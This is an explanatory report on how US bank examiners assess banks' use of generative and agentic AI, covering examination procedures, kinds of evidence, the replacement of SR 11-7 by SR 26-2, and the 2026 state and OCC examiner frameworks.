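# What Bank Examiners Ask About Generative AI, and Whether Their Examinations Test How It Behaves

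## How a bank examination works and what counts as evidence in it

A bank examination is an inspection of a bank by the government agency that supervises it. The agency's examiners have legal access to the bank's records, staff and systems, and they report to its directors on how well the bank manages its risks. Since 2026, US examiners have routinely asked banks how they use generative AI, which produces text, code or images. What they can learn from the answers depends on how an examination runs and what they accept as evidence.

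Supervision differs from regulation. *Evolving Bank Supervision* (Hsu, 2024) compares regulation to speed limits and supervision to safe driving. Michael Hsu was then acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. An examiner can object to an imprudent practice that no rule forbids, and so can examine how a bank uses a new technology before rules for it exist.

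### Who examines which bank

Which agencies examine a bank depends first on who chartered it. The OCC examines national banks, federal savings associations and the federally licensed branches of foreign banks. A state-chartered bank is examined by both its state's banking agency and a federal agency, which is the Federal Reserve if the bank is a member of the Federal Reserve System and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) if it is not. State and federal examiners work jointly or take turns, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). The state agencies' association is the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS).

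At banks with more than $10 billion in assets, only the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau may examine for compliance with most federal consumer finance laws. The other agencies still examine for compliance with a few statutes, including the section of the Federal Trade Commission Act that forbids unfair or deceptive practices. Examiners from two agencies could therefore look into a chatbot that misleads customers about fees at a large national bank.

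The OCC supervises larger banks more closely. Its handbook for examiners, *Bank Supervision Process* (2018), roughly defines community banks as those with up to $10 billion in assets, midsize banks as those with up to $50 billion, and large banks as those with more. A community bank has a portfolio manager, an examiner who typically looks after several banks and keeps in touch with their managers between visits. Each midsize or large bank has an examiner-in-charge who works only on that bank, and the largest and most complex banks also have a full-time resident team. The OCC's examiners-in-charge at large banks had on average 29 years at the agency when Hsu spoke. Specialists in a single subject, such as liquidity or cyber risk, support them by comparing that subject across many banks.

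Federal law requires a full-scope, on-site examination of each insured bank every 12 or 18 months. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026) announced in September that more small banks could move to the longer interval. Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*, reported the regulators' estimate that as many as 188 may qualify. In the 18 months between examinations, a vendor could replace the model behind a small bank's chatbot more than once.

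An examination of a large bank consists of work done over a year or more. According to the OCC's *Large Bank Supervision* (2018), the resident team reviews the bank's condition every quarter and also carries out target examinations, each on one product, function or risk. A target examination of credit cards may cover bad debts, fraud, processing errors and faulty disclosures. Examiners who wanted to look closely at a bank's use of generative AI would probably use a target examination or a focused review, which is shorter and mainly for gathering information.

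### One examination from planning to rating

The examiner-in-charge begins with a written strategy for the bank. It lists what the team wants to find out, the activities planned for each quarter, and the workdays and expertise they require. At a large bank, a deputy comptroller approves the strategy. It draws on the bank's risks and the agency's priorities for the year, so a subject that is in neither is unlikely to get many workdays.

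Examiners then send a request letter, which lists the documents that the bank must have ready. An older edition of the OCC's *Community Bank Supervision* includes a standard letter as an appendix. For a chatbot, the list might cover the bank's AI policy, the vendor's contract and the results of any tests. Handing over such files carries a risk of its own. In July 2026, the three federal agencies committed to collecting and storing less of the most sensitive material in the OCC's *Joint Statement on Identifying and Handling Highly Sensitive Information During Examinations* (2026). Examiners could instead read it on the bank's premises, Sanneh (2026) reported in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*.

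At an entrance meeting, the examiner-in-charge explains the scope of the work and each examiner's part in it. The team then reviews the bank's policies, processes, staff and control systems. In every cycle, examiners must also review at least some of the internal auditors' working papers to decide how far they can rely on the auditors' work elsewhere. Where the bank uses a statistical model, they have also drawn on federal agencies' guidance about model risk (the risk of loss or bad decisions from a model that is wrong or misused). The agencies replaced that guidance in April 2026 with a text that leaves out generative AI.

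Examiners also conduct interviews while they review documents, and this part of the job leaves the least public record. Hsu compared interviewing to investigative journalism and thought that the ability to ask probing questions separates great supervisors from good ones.

Examiners then test some of what the bank has told them, usually on a sample. An OCC booklet explains how to choose the sample, either by judgement (the largest or newest loans, for example) or by statistical methods that allow an inference about the whole portfolio. With a loan file, the examiner can check whether the lending officer followed the bank's policy and whether the documents support the decision. The OCC also tells examiners to run their own independent tests of the bank's most important controls, and to do more of this testing where they find greater risk. Examiners use their judgement to decide how many transactions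 to test.

Examiners do test things for themselves, but mostly by tracing what the bank did through records the bank keeps. They seldom ask customers whether those records are right, a step the OCC calls direct confirmation. It requires a deputy comptroller's approval, and the handbook describes it as rare.

At the end of an examination, the examiner-in-charge holds an exit meeting with the bank's managers to go through the findings and ask them to commit to corrections. A supervisory letter usually follows a target examination. At least once in each cycle, the board of directors receives a full report of examination, which includes the bank's ratings. The main rating, CAMELS, is named after its components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. It runs from 1 (best) to 5. Examiners rate areas such as information technology and consumer compliance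 separately. AI has no rating of its own, so a badly run chatbot would most naturally count against a bank under management, information technology or consumer compliance.

### From an observation to a public order

What a bank must do about a criticism depends on the criticism's form. The mildest form is a supervisory observation. The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a manual for its examiners, requires an observation to state in writing that the bank need not act on it, and bars examiners from tracking whether the bank does. Examiners may still consider the underlying facts when they assign a rating.

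A matter requiring attention, or MRA, is the first criticism that obliges a bank to correct a practice. The OCC can issue one on either of two grounds. The first is a practice that is imprudent by generally accepted standards and has materially harmed the bank's finances, or could reasonably be expected to harm them or the deposit insurance fund. The second is a substantive violation of banking law, such as one that forms a pattern or has more than a minimal effect on customers. The OCC and the FDIC narrowed the grounds for MRAs in a rule that took effect on 2 November (Federal Register, 2026). Each MRA deals with a single concern, and examiners must record its cause, its possible consequences, the correction they expect and what the managers have promised, with dates and names. They close the MRA once they confirm that the correction is in place and works.

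If a bank's chatbot occasionally gave a clumsy answer, examiners would be unlikely to make more than an observation. They would have a much better case for an MRA if the chatbot had for months given customers a wrong deadline for disputing a charge, and the error broke a consumer law.

Enforcement actions are more serious than an MRA, and the OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026) divides them into informal and formal. The usual informal action is a memorandum of understanding, for a bank that has failed to correct an MRA in time. The usual formal action is a cease-and-desist order, called a consent order when the bank's board agrees to it. A federal court can enforce the order, and violating it can lead to fines. A wilful violation is a ground for putting the bank into receivership. The OCC normally escalates one step at a time but may skip steps, and it moves faster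 against large banks.

The OCC can also issue a notice of deficiency and require a corrective plan when a bank has serious or repeated weaknesses in information technology that are unlikely to cause it material financial harm. A weakness in an AI system that does not meet the financial test for an MRA might still qualify for such a notice.

### What the public can see

Outsiders can see almost none of this, because examination reports, ratings, MRAs and letters between banks and examiners are confidential supervisory information. Apart from listed exceptions, a bank may not share them without the agency's permission. It may not even reveal that an informal enforcement action exists. The main exception to this confidentiality is cease-and-desist orders, which the law requires the OCC to publish.

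The OCC (2026) defended this secrecy in a proposal to loosen its confidentiality rules, arguing that supervision depends on candour from both sides and that a leaked criticism could drive away customers or even start a run on a bank. It also conceded that the current rules hinder government accountability by limiting what the public can learn about how it supervises. But the changes would mostly help banks, by letting them share confidential findings without prior approval in six situations, such as merger talks, each with a defined kind of recipient. Researchers and journalists would still see few or no examination findings about AI.

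The public record of how examiners treat generative AI therefore consists of published guidance, officials' speeches, press reports that rely on unnamed sources, and the few cases that end in public orders. This record is skewed because the orders come from the worst cases or the most stubborn banks, while problems that examiners find and banks quietly fix don't appear in it. Hsu made a similar complaint about supervision in general, that the public notices it only when it fails. The absence of a public finding about a bank's chatbot is weak evidence in either direction, since examiners may have tested the chatbot thoroughly and found it sound, or may never have tried it.

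### Why a language model is an awkward thing to examine

Most generative AI that produces text relies on a large language model, which developers train on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. When a customer asks a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The software picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats these steps until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can produce two different answers, and an early difference of one word can change the rest of the answer. Operators can reduce the variation by always taking the most probable fragment. Even then, small numerical differences in the computation may change a word, and answers will shift whenever the vendor updates the model or the bank edits the instructions and documents that go in with each question. A conventional credit-scoring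 formula, by contrast, gives the same score for the same data until somebody changes it. A correct answer from a chatbot is only one of many it could have given, so it is weak evidence of how the chatbot will answer the next customer who words the question differently. Errors can do more harm with agentic AI, which takes actions through software tools, such as moving money, with limited human direction.

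### Four kinds of evidence

The evidence an examiner might use to judge such a system falls roughly into four kinds. This classification is unofficial, but it separates kinds of evidence that the phrase "the examiners looked at the bank's AI" doesn't distinguish. A customer-service chatbot can illustrate all four.

| Kind of evidence | What it consists of | Example for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
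| Documents | Papers that set out what the bank intends, requires or reports | The written policy on what the chatbot may discuss |
| Proof that a control operated | Records that a safeguard worked on particular occasions | A log showing that staff reviewed flagged answers |
| Records of outcomes | Data on what happened to real customers | Complaints, and counts of wrong answers |
| Direct tests by the supervisor | The examiner's own trials of the system | Test questions that the examiner puts to the chatbot |

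A chatbot may give tax advice even when a policy forbids it. The review log is better evidence because it shows that someone reviewed the flagged answers, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers recognised wrong answers or whether the filter flagged the right ones. Complaints come from real use and can be numerous, but a customer who believes a false answer has no reason to complain. An examiner's own questions can uncover that kind of error, though a few dozen questions cover very little of what thousands of customers will ask. The order in the table is therefore not a simple ranking, since a year of good error records may well be better evidence than an afternoon of an examiner's questions.

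The table also doesn't show that a document can report a behavioural test. Suppose a bank put 2,000 questions to its chatbot before launch, marked the answers and wrote up the error rate. An examiner who reads that write-up learns something about how the chatbot behaves, and probably more than a short trial could show. But the bank, or a vendor working for it, chose the questions, decided what counted as an error and wrote the summary. A record of any piece of evidence therefore needs to include both what it shows and who produced it. Sometimes the bank and the examiner both contribute, as when the bank runs a test on questions the examiner chose.

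Supervisors rely on banks' own checking by design, so it matters who produced the evidence. When examiners verify that a bank has complied with an enforcement action, the OCC requires them to rely substantially on the work of the bank's internal auditors, provided that the examiners have rated the audit function satisfactory. Examiners may ask for limited further information if they have specific doubts about the auditors' coverage. This reliance is reasonable because no agency has the staff to redo a large bank's work, but it means that a finding of "corrected" can rest mainly on evidence from the bank.

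The independent tests that the OCC asks its examiners to perform must be classified with the same care. An examiner who draws forty flagged conversations from the log and confirms that an employee signed off on each one has independently tested only the review procedure, so the result is the second kind of evidence. It would be the fourth kind only if the examiner put questions to the chatbot and judged the answers.

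## Model risk guidance from SR 11-7 to SR 26-2, and where generative AI fell out of it

For 15 years, examiners reviewed banks' statistical models using guidance known as SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that introduced it. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued it in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. The older guidance suits credit-scoring formulas well but only partly fits chatbots. The agencies left generative AI out of the new text and told banks to control it by other means.

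### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), attached to SR 11-7, defines a model as a quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn data into quantitative estimates. The inputs may be qualitative or based on an expert's opinion, as long as the output is a number. A formula that turns an applicant's payment history into a probability of default is plainly a model. A chatbot is a doubtful case because it calculates probabilities but outputs text. For methods outside the definition, the agencies asked in a footnote for "a rigorous control process" but did not describe one.

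A model can cause harm because it is wrong or because someone misuses it. A formula based on credit-card customers may predict their defaults accurately but predict poorly if a bank uses it for small businesses.

The main safeguard in SR 11-7 is effective challenge, which means critical analysis by people who can find a model's limits and get the model changed. It depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on the launch date, and no influence if the head of the business can ignore their memos. As a practical sign of influence, the agencies suggested a record of cases where the bank had changed a model, or its use of one, because of a reviewer's findings.

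Much of this challenge takes place in validation, the check that a model works as intended and that its limits are known. People who neither built the model nor use it should do this work, or at least review it critically. Validation has three parts. Validators evaluate conceptual soundness by studying the model's design, its data and its developers' evidence to judge whether the method makes sense for its purpose. Ongoing monitoring begins at launch and checks that the model still works as products, customers and markets change. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. The agencies told banks to review each model at least once a year and validate any material change. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them.

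Banks also had to keep a firm-wide inventory listing each model's purpose, inputs, restrictions, dates of last update and validation, and the names of the people responsible. The documentation had to let someone unfamiliar with a model understand how it operates and what its limits are. The agencies named supervisors among those who benefit from good documentation.

### How examiners used it

The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), presents SR 11-7 as a text for supervisors as well as banks. The OCC's handbook booklet *Model Risk Management* (2021), which the agency withdrew along with SR 11-7, later gave national bank examiners detailed procedures. The procedures devote 3 pages to how much model risk a bank has and 24 to how well the bank manages it, followed by a 19-page questionnaire on internal controls. Page counts are a crude guide, but they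 suggest that examiners were meant to spend far more time on a bank's management of its models than on the models themselves.

The booklet came out more than a year before ChatGPT, yet it lists chatbots among banks' uses of AI. The OCC noted that some AI might meet the definition of a model and that AI's outputs aren't always numbers. But it said a bank's risk management should match the risk of "the function that the AI supports", however the bank classified the system. An examiner could therefore ask how a bank had tested its chatbot without first deciding whether it was a model.

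SR 11-7 was not legally binding, but readers sometimes took its advice as a requirement. For example, some took the annual review to mean a full validation every year, although it could simply confirm earlier work. In 2025, the OCC told community banks that it did not require a full validation every year. Examiners would not criticise a bank solely for how often it validated its models if its approach suited its risks, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*.

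The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule, but only for the purposes of the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. Senator Thom Tillis had asked whether it covered SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve had never submitted. The Federal Reserve told the GAO that such letters bind no institution. GAO's *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) found that the Act covers even non-binding guidance, and that SR 11-7 qualified because it set expectations for banks' policies and could lead banks to change how they operate. GAO did not find that banks had to comply with the letter.

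### A scorecard and an assistant under the same three checks

Suppose a bank uses a credit scorecard to decide on card applications and a chatbot to answer customers' questions. The bank built the scorecard from its past borrowers' records. The scorecard assigns points for factors such as income and missed payments, and converts the total into a probability of default. The chatbot runs on a vendor's language model, to which the bank has added its own instructions and documents.

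To judge the scorecard's conceptual soundness, a validator can ask why each variable is in the formula and whether the past borrowers resemble today's applicants. The validator can also raise an applicant's income by 1% and see how much the score changes. Under SR 11-7, an unexpectedly large change can indicate an unstable model. Extreme inputs are also easy to list, such as an income of zero or forty missed payments.

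A validator can still review everything the bank added to the assistant and question the decision to use a language model for this job. The vendor's model is much harder to assess. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to obtain information about the data behind a vendor's model and judge how well those data represent the bank's own situation. Language model vendors rarely disclose their training data in that detail. Even with a complete list of the training documents, a validator could not predict how the model would answer a question about overdraft fees.

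The agencies foresaw part of this difficulty in 2011 and advised banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking (comparing a model with another model or source of data) when a vendor withholds its code. A bank can do both with the assistant by rewording a question in many ways and by putting it to a rival's model. But nobody can say in advance how much an answer ought to change. Replacing "credit" with "debit" should change the answer and adding "please" should not, so somebody has to read the answers and decide. Nobody can list the extreme questions that customers might ask, either.

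Monitoring applies better to the assistant. For the scorecard, the bank watches for applicants who differ from its past borrowers and for loan officers who keep overruling the score. Under SR 11-7, repeated overrides are a likely sign that a model needs revision. The bank can track similar signs for the assistant, such as how often employees have to correct its answers. It can also ask the assistant the same few hundred questions every week and compare the results.

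Banks have weak control over changes to a vendor's language model. Under SR 11-7, only approved people should be able to change a model's code, and a log should record every change. The bank can manage its own instructions this way, but the vendor can update the model without telling anyone. A contract can keep the bank on a fixed version until the vendor retires it. Without such a contract, the weekly questions may be the bank's only warning, and they will catch only changes that affect the answers. If the bank runs several tools on the same vendor's model, one update could alter them all. SR 11-7 told banks to consider this kind of shared dependence when they assessed their total model risk.

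Monitoring should also verify that any use of a model beyond its original scope is valid. A bank employee has to decide to use the card scorecard for car loans, but a customer can widen the assistant's scope by asking it about inheritance tax. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) described banks racing to understand the risks of such "multi-purpose bots". A bank can add a filter that refuses questions about tax, but it then has to validate the filter too.

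The two systems differ most in outcomes analysis. Suppose the scorecard gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 3% chance of defaulting within a year. The bank should expect about 300 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation would be the square root of 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97, or about 17. The count would then fall between roughly 267 and 333 about 95% of the time. But a recession pushes many people into default together, so the real range is wider. Still, 450 defaults in an ordinary year would be strong evidence against the scorecard, even if its design had looked sensible.

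A bank cannot check the assistant's answers against a later event in the same way. A customer's question about why a payment failed could have a dozen good answers. Employees can mark some answers against a fact, such as the late fee in the bank's published schedule. For others, such as an explanation of how interest builds up, they must judge whether the answer is accurate and complete, and two markers may disagree. SR 11-7 allows expert judgement in outcomes analysis, so marking answers is compatible with it. But the resulting error rate applies only to the sampled questions and the bank's own marking standard, and finding rare errors takes a great many questions.

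A bank could therefore have tested the assistant's answers under SR 11-7 without much difficulty, but it would have struggled with the checks that depend on knowing how the vendor built the model or on the model staying the same.

### What the agencies changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) narrows the definition of a model. The method must now be "complex", and a method that applies only mathematical theories no longer counts. The definition also excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. SR 26-2 also narrows model risk from the potential for adverse consequences, which in SR 11-7 included damage to a bank's reputation, to the potential for "adverse financial consequences". If a customer loses the chance to dispute a charge because of a wrong answer,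 the bank itself may lose no money, so the older definition covers the case more clearly.

More depends on materiality under SR 26-2 than under SR 11-7. A bank judges how material a model is by its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much the bank's business decisions rely on the output. For a model it deems immaterial, the bank may do little more than identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. SR 11-7 also called for banks to consider materiality, but it still called for a yearly review of every model.

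The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. SR 11-7 had no such threshold, and smaller banks were asked to apply it in proportion to their size and use of models. The new guidance may still apply to a smaller bank if its models are numerous and complex, or if its activities go beyond traditional community banking. The agencies describe this limit with different emphasis. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that the guidance generally does not apply to smaller banks without significant exposure to model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that it applies to all community banks, subject to the limits in the text.

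Effective challenge survives almost intact, as do the three parts of validation. The wording around them is weaker.

| Subject | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of review | At least once a year for each model | Varies with the model, its purpose and how often it changes |
| Use before validation | Only with other controls, where a lack of data or similar limits prevent validation | Also possible for an urgent business need, with closer attention to limits |
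| Inventory | Banks should keep one for the whole firm | "Common industry practice" |
| Documentation | Without it, risk management "will be ineffective" | It "helps to support" risk management |
| Vendor's evidence | Banks should require evidence of how the vendor developed and tested the model | Sound practice includes understanding the model's design, data and performance |

The word "should" appears on almost every page of SR 11-7. In SR 26-2 it appears once, in the footnote about generative AI.

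The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The Federal Reserve had already told the GAO in 2019 that its letters were not binding, but SR 11-7 set out what supervisors expected of banks and contained no assurance about criticism. The FDIC's own letter is more cautious, stating that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. An FDIC examiner might take that to mean that non-compliance can count alongside some other failing.

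The agencies now accept that, for some models, benchmarking or measures of interpretability may be more practical than evaluating the model's theory. Language models are a fairly good example of such models, so this change would have helped a validator assess the assistant. But the guidance does not cover language models of this kind.

### What footnotes 3 and 1 leave in place

In footnote 3 of SR 26-2, the agencies say generative and agentic AI models are "not within the scope of this guidance" because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies still hold banks responsible for these models, and say a bank's existing risk management "should guide" how it controls any tool the guidance does not cover. Other AI, such as a machine-learning model that predicts defaults, remains in scope.

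Rapid change is a better reason to avoid detailed rules than to exclude generative AI from SR 26-2, which has hardly any detailed rules. Its principles, such as testing a system before use and having independent experts challenge it, are general enough to apply to several generations of language models. A stronger argument for the exclusion is that some parts of validation fit these systems badly. If the agencies had included chatbots, banks might have spent months documenting the conceptual soundness of a model whose training data they had never seen.

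The boundary also depends on the technology rather than how the bank uses it. If the bank replaced its scorecard with a language model that reads applicants' bank statements and produces a probability of default, the new system would fall outside the guidance, even though its output would still be a number used for the same lending decision. Under the 2021 booklet, the risk of that decision would have determined how closely the bank had to control either system.

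Commentators disagreed about what the exclusion meant. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must sort out many concerns about AI for themselves, especially about agentic AI. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* denies that regulators were stepping back and attributes the exclusion to the speed of change. The footnote is consistent with both views, because the agencies say there that they expect governance but don't describe it.

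Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave only a little more direction in a speech on 1 May. She expected "other risk-management and governance practices" to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI, according to the Federal Reserve's text. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that she also wanted regulators to assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future". The agencies' guidance on third-party risk is the obvious place to look for direction on a vendor's chatbot, but Bowman called it "vague in its scope and application" and said that work to update it was under way.

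Footnote 1 limits the assurance about criticism. Supervisors may still act on violations of law or on "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". The footnote concerns models that the guidance covers, but the power to act comes from banking law, so excluding generative AI from the guidance doesn't remove that power. An examiner could still rely on consumer law if the assistant's errors violated it.

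An examiner would find it harder to justify a matter requiring attention (MRA) if a bank had barely tested an assistant but its use had broken no law. The MRA would then depend partly on whether the bank's practice was imprudent by generally accepted standards. SR 11-7 gave examiners a shared description of what careful banks do with models. Because SR 26-2 has no such description for generative AI, examiners would have to draw the standard from other guidance or from what comparable banks do.

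### The request for information that has yet to appear

In its April bulletin, the OCC announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management generally and, in particular, on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have published it by early December 2026. Troutman's *Banking Regulatory Agencies Seek Information on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a separate, earlier request, in which five federal agencies asked on 29 March 2021 how financial institutions managed the risks of AI and what obstacles they faced in adopting it.

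Pape (2026) wrote in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that by September 2026 the agencies had spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance, while a group of attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. In November, without waiting for the joint request, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework that it considers more applicable to generative and agentic systems.

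## What examiners ask banks about generative AI

Examiners' document request letters are confidential, so outsiders know what examiners ask about generative AI mainly from three sources. In June 2026, Reuters reported on questions examiners were already asking, relying on three unnamed people. CSBS, the state agencies' association, published a framework for state examiners on 16 September, and the OCC published one for its own examiners on 4 November. Both frameworks are official, but they set out questions examiners may raise, and outsiders can't tell how often examiners raise them.

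### The questions that Reuters reported

According to Reuters, examiners asked banks to map where they used AI in lending, customer checks and sanctions screening, which checks customers and payments against government lists of people and companies that banks may not deal with. They asked about limits on the AI systems, the data the systems could reach and human review of the systems' work. They also asked about shutdown switches, fallback plans, and the vendors and subcontractors behind each system.

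Lending and sanctions screening are sensible places to start because both carry legal duties that a bank can't transfer to a vendor. A US lender that refuses an application must generally tell the applicant the main reasons. The Treasury can penalise a bank for a payment to a sanctioned person even if nobody at the bank knew the payment was prohibited. A language model that summarises an applicant's file or dismisses a sanctions alert could therefore contribute to a violation without interacting with a customer.

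The question about subcontractors matters because a bank may buy its assistant from a software company that rents a language model from a developer. The developer may run the model in a cloud company's data centre, and the bank may have a contract only with the software company. If the developer retires the model or the data centre fails, the assistant will change or stop, and the bank may have no right to a warning from the developer or the cloud company.

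Three sources make it credible that examiners asked these questions at some banks, but they don't show how many banks were asked. The list of subjects also doesn't show what evidence examiners accepted. For example, an examiner covering human review may get a yes and a copy of the procedure by asking whether employees review the system's output. Asking for last month's reviews, including those where the reviewer disagreed with the system, will get records.

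### The framework for state examiners

In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, CSBS described its framework as a resource to help state examiners assess the use and risks of AI. The framework covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial institutions, including mortgage lenders and money transmitters. It contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners "may use", according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies' own examiners do the inspecting, so the framework's effect depends on how much of it each agency adopts.

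State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, most of them small. CSBS's *Annual Report 2025* counts 3,472 state-supervised banks, with combined assets of more than $8.38 trillion, or 33% of the industry's total. That averages about $2.4 billion per bank, compared with about $18 billion for the remaining 900 or so banks. A bank with $2.4 billion in assets is unlikely to build its own language model or employ many people who could test one. State examiners will therefore probably deal mostly with vendors' products, and much of the technical evidence they see will come from those vendors.

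PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) pointed out that the state framework covers generative AI, which the federal agencies left out of SR 26-2. By mid-November, states were starting to cover AI in routine supervision, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026). Banks and nonbanks were getting more concrete expectations for documenting how they use AI, manage its risks and protect consumers.

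The framework may therefore matter more in practice than the phrase "may use" suggests. Once examiners routinely ask for a document, banks will start to prepare it in advance. A document request has an advantage over a question, because a bank without the document must either admit that or write one quickly. But a bank can write quite a good AI policy in the several weeks it may have between the request letter and the visit. To find out whether the policy guided anyone's work, an examiner would have to check its date and look at earlier records.

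### What the OCC published in November

The OCC issued its framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), as Bulletin 2026-54. James Gallagher, the OCC's chief national bank examiner, signed it. It covers banks' ordinary business, including credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service.

The title is misleading to anyone who knows "superintelligence" from AI research, where it usually means a system far more capable than any human. The OCC, citing an executive order from autumn 2026, uses "super intelligence" (SI) to mean everything that federal law had called artificial intelligence, plus the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities." SI therefore includes a chatbot that tells customers a branch's opening hours. It also includes machine-learning models that predict defaults, although SR 26-2 already covers those models and the framework is mainly for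 generative and agentic AI.

The OCC discloses in another footnote that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. In an examination, this would count as a statement that a control exists, but a record of what the human changed would be better evidence that the control worked.

The OCC said that its framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks and that the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably read it closely anyway, since a bank that expects an examination has good reason to organize its files around it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, repeats the OCC's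 disclaimer but recommends the framework as a guide to what examiners may consider.

The OCC's guidance to examiners on banks' use of super intelligence (SI) is looser than the word "playbook" suggests in *OCC gives examiners a six-pillar playbook for bank super intelligence use* (Jaeger, 2026). The OCC writes that a bank's controls "could" become more intense as the possible consequences of failure grow, and that higher-consequence uses "may" warrant more independent validation. It does use "should" when it tells examiners not to treat SI as a separate category of risk. It also writes that banks "should" identify, measure, monitor and control the risks that SI adds to existing categories, such as credit or compliance risk, but banks already have to do that for their risks in general.

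This wording limits how examiners can use the framework. Suppose a bank has never tested whether it can suspend an agent that issues refunds. An examiner using the framework might notice the omission, but could not cite the framework as the standard the bank failed to meet, because the OCC has disclaimed that use. An MRA would need another basis, such as a violation of law.

The instruction not to treat SI as a separate risk lets examiners use the standards and staff they already have for operational, compliance and credit risk. It also spares banks from defining a separate risk appetite, the amount of risk the board is willing to accept. But no single risk category has to include everything that depends on the same model. If one vendor's model runs a bank's chatbot, fraud alerts and loan summaries, three specialists could each examine one use and find the dependence tolerable. The OCC says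 it is not asking banks to aggregate SI risk. Banks can still choose to do so, and Morrison Foerster lists "concentrations" among the subjects a bank's internal reports may include.

### Ranking uses by their consequences

The OCC suggests that a bank may classify each use of AI by its potential consequences, the "transfer of agency", and the degree of human oversight. Transfer of agency roughly means how far the bank lets the system decide or act in place of a person. The OCC would give these factors more weight than technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps employees draft internal text.

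This partly restores the approach of the OCC's withdrawn 2021 booklet. Examiners still choose between SR 26-2 and the new framework based on the type of technology, but within the framework, how a bank uses the technology matters more than its type.

Morrison Foerster's summary gives a longer list of factors. It includes how much a decision matters, whether the bank can reverse it, how sensitive the data are, how well anyone can explain the output and what the system has permission to do. These factors can point in different directions. Suppose a bank uses the same language model for three jobs:

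- It drafts internal memos, which an employee reads and can correct.
- It answers customers' questions, and nobody checks the answers before customers see them.
- It issues refunds of up to $200 without asking anyone.

The memo drafter clearly belongs in the lowest tier. The refund agent has the most autonomy and moves the bank's money, which are reasons to put it in the highest tier. A bank that gives more weight to reversibility could reasonably put the customer assistant above it. The bank can cap its losses on refunds and sometimes recover a mistaken one, but a customer who misses the deadline for disputing a charge because of the assistant's wrong answer may never get the money back. The OCC calls both its tiering method and its tier definitions "illustrative", so it does not oblige a bank to weigh the factors in any one way.

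The tier matters to the examination because the OCC has told examiners to tailor their work to how material each use is. If they start from the bank's own classification, a use the bank has wrongly put in a low tier may get little attention. An examiner could guard against this by checking what the accounts of a few low-tier systems have permission to do. This would make it easy to spot a supposed drafting tool with access to the payment system.

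A bank may also need to reclassify a use after a material change. Giving the customer assistant the power to issue refunds is clearly one. An update to the vendor's model is a harder case, because it may change the assistant's answers without changing its job.

### What the components cover

The OCC's framework groups sixteen components under six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. It covers them in about ten pages, little more than half a page each. The withdrawn booklet on model risk was several times as long, but the OCC plans to update the framework regularly, and a short text is easier to revise.

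To document a system's purpose, a bank may write down what the system is and is not for, who or what may use it, which data it may use, and which actions it may take. The bank may also specify when a person must review the system's work or suspend the system. An examiner can compare this document with the system's settings and find problems without prompting the system. For example, the document may prohibit an assistant from closing accounts while its software permissions allow it to do so.

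The OCC distinguishes two forms of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system and has the authority and "practical ability" to intervene, in Morrison Foerster's summary. The choice may depend partly on volume. If an agent handles 6,000 disputed charges a day and a careful review takes three minutes, reviewing them all takes 300 hours, a full day's work for about 38 people. A bank that bought the agent to save labour will be tempted to have a few employees watch a dashboard instead. An examiner would then want to know whether those employees could stop a bad decision before it took effect.

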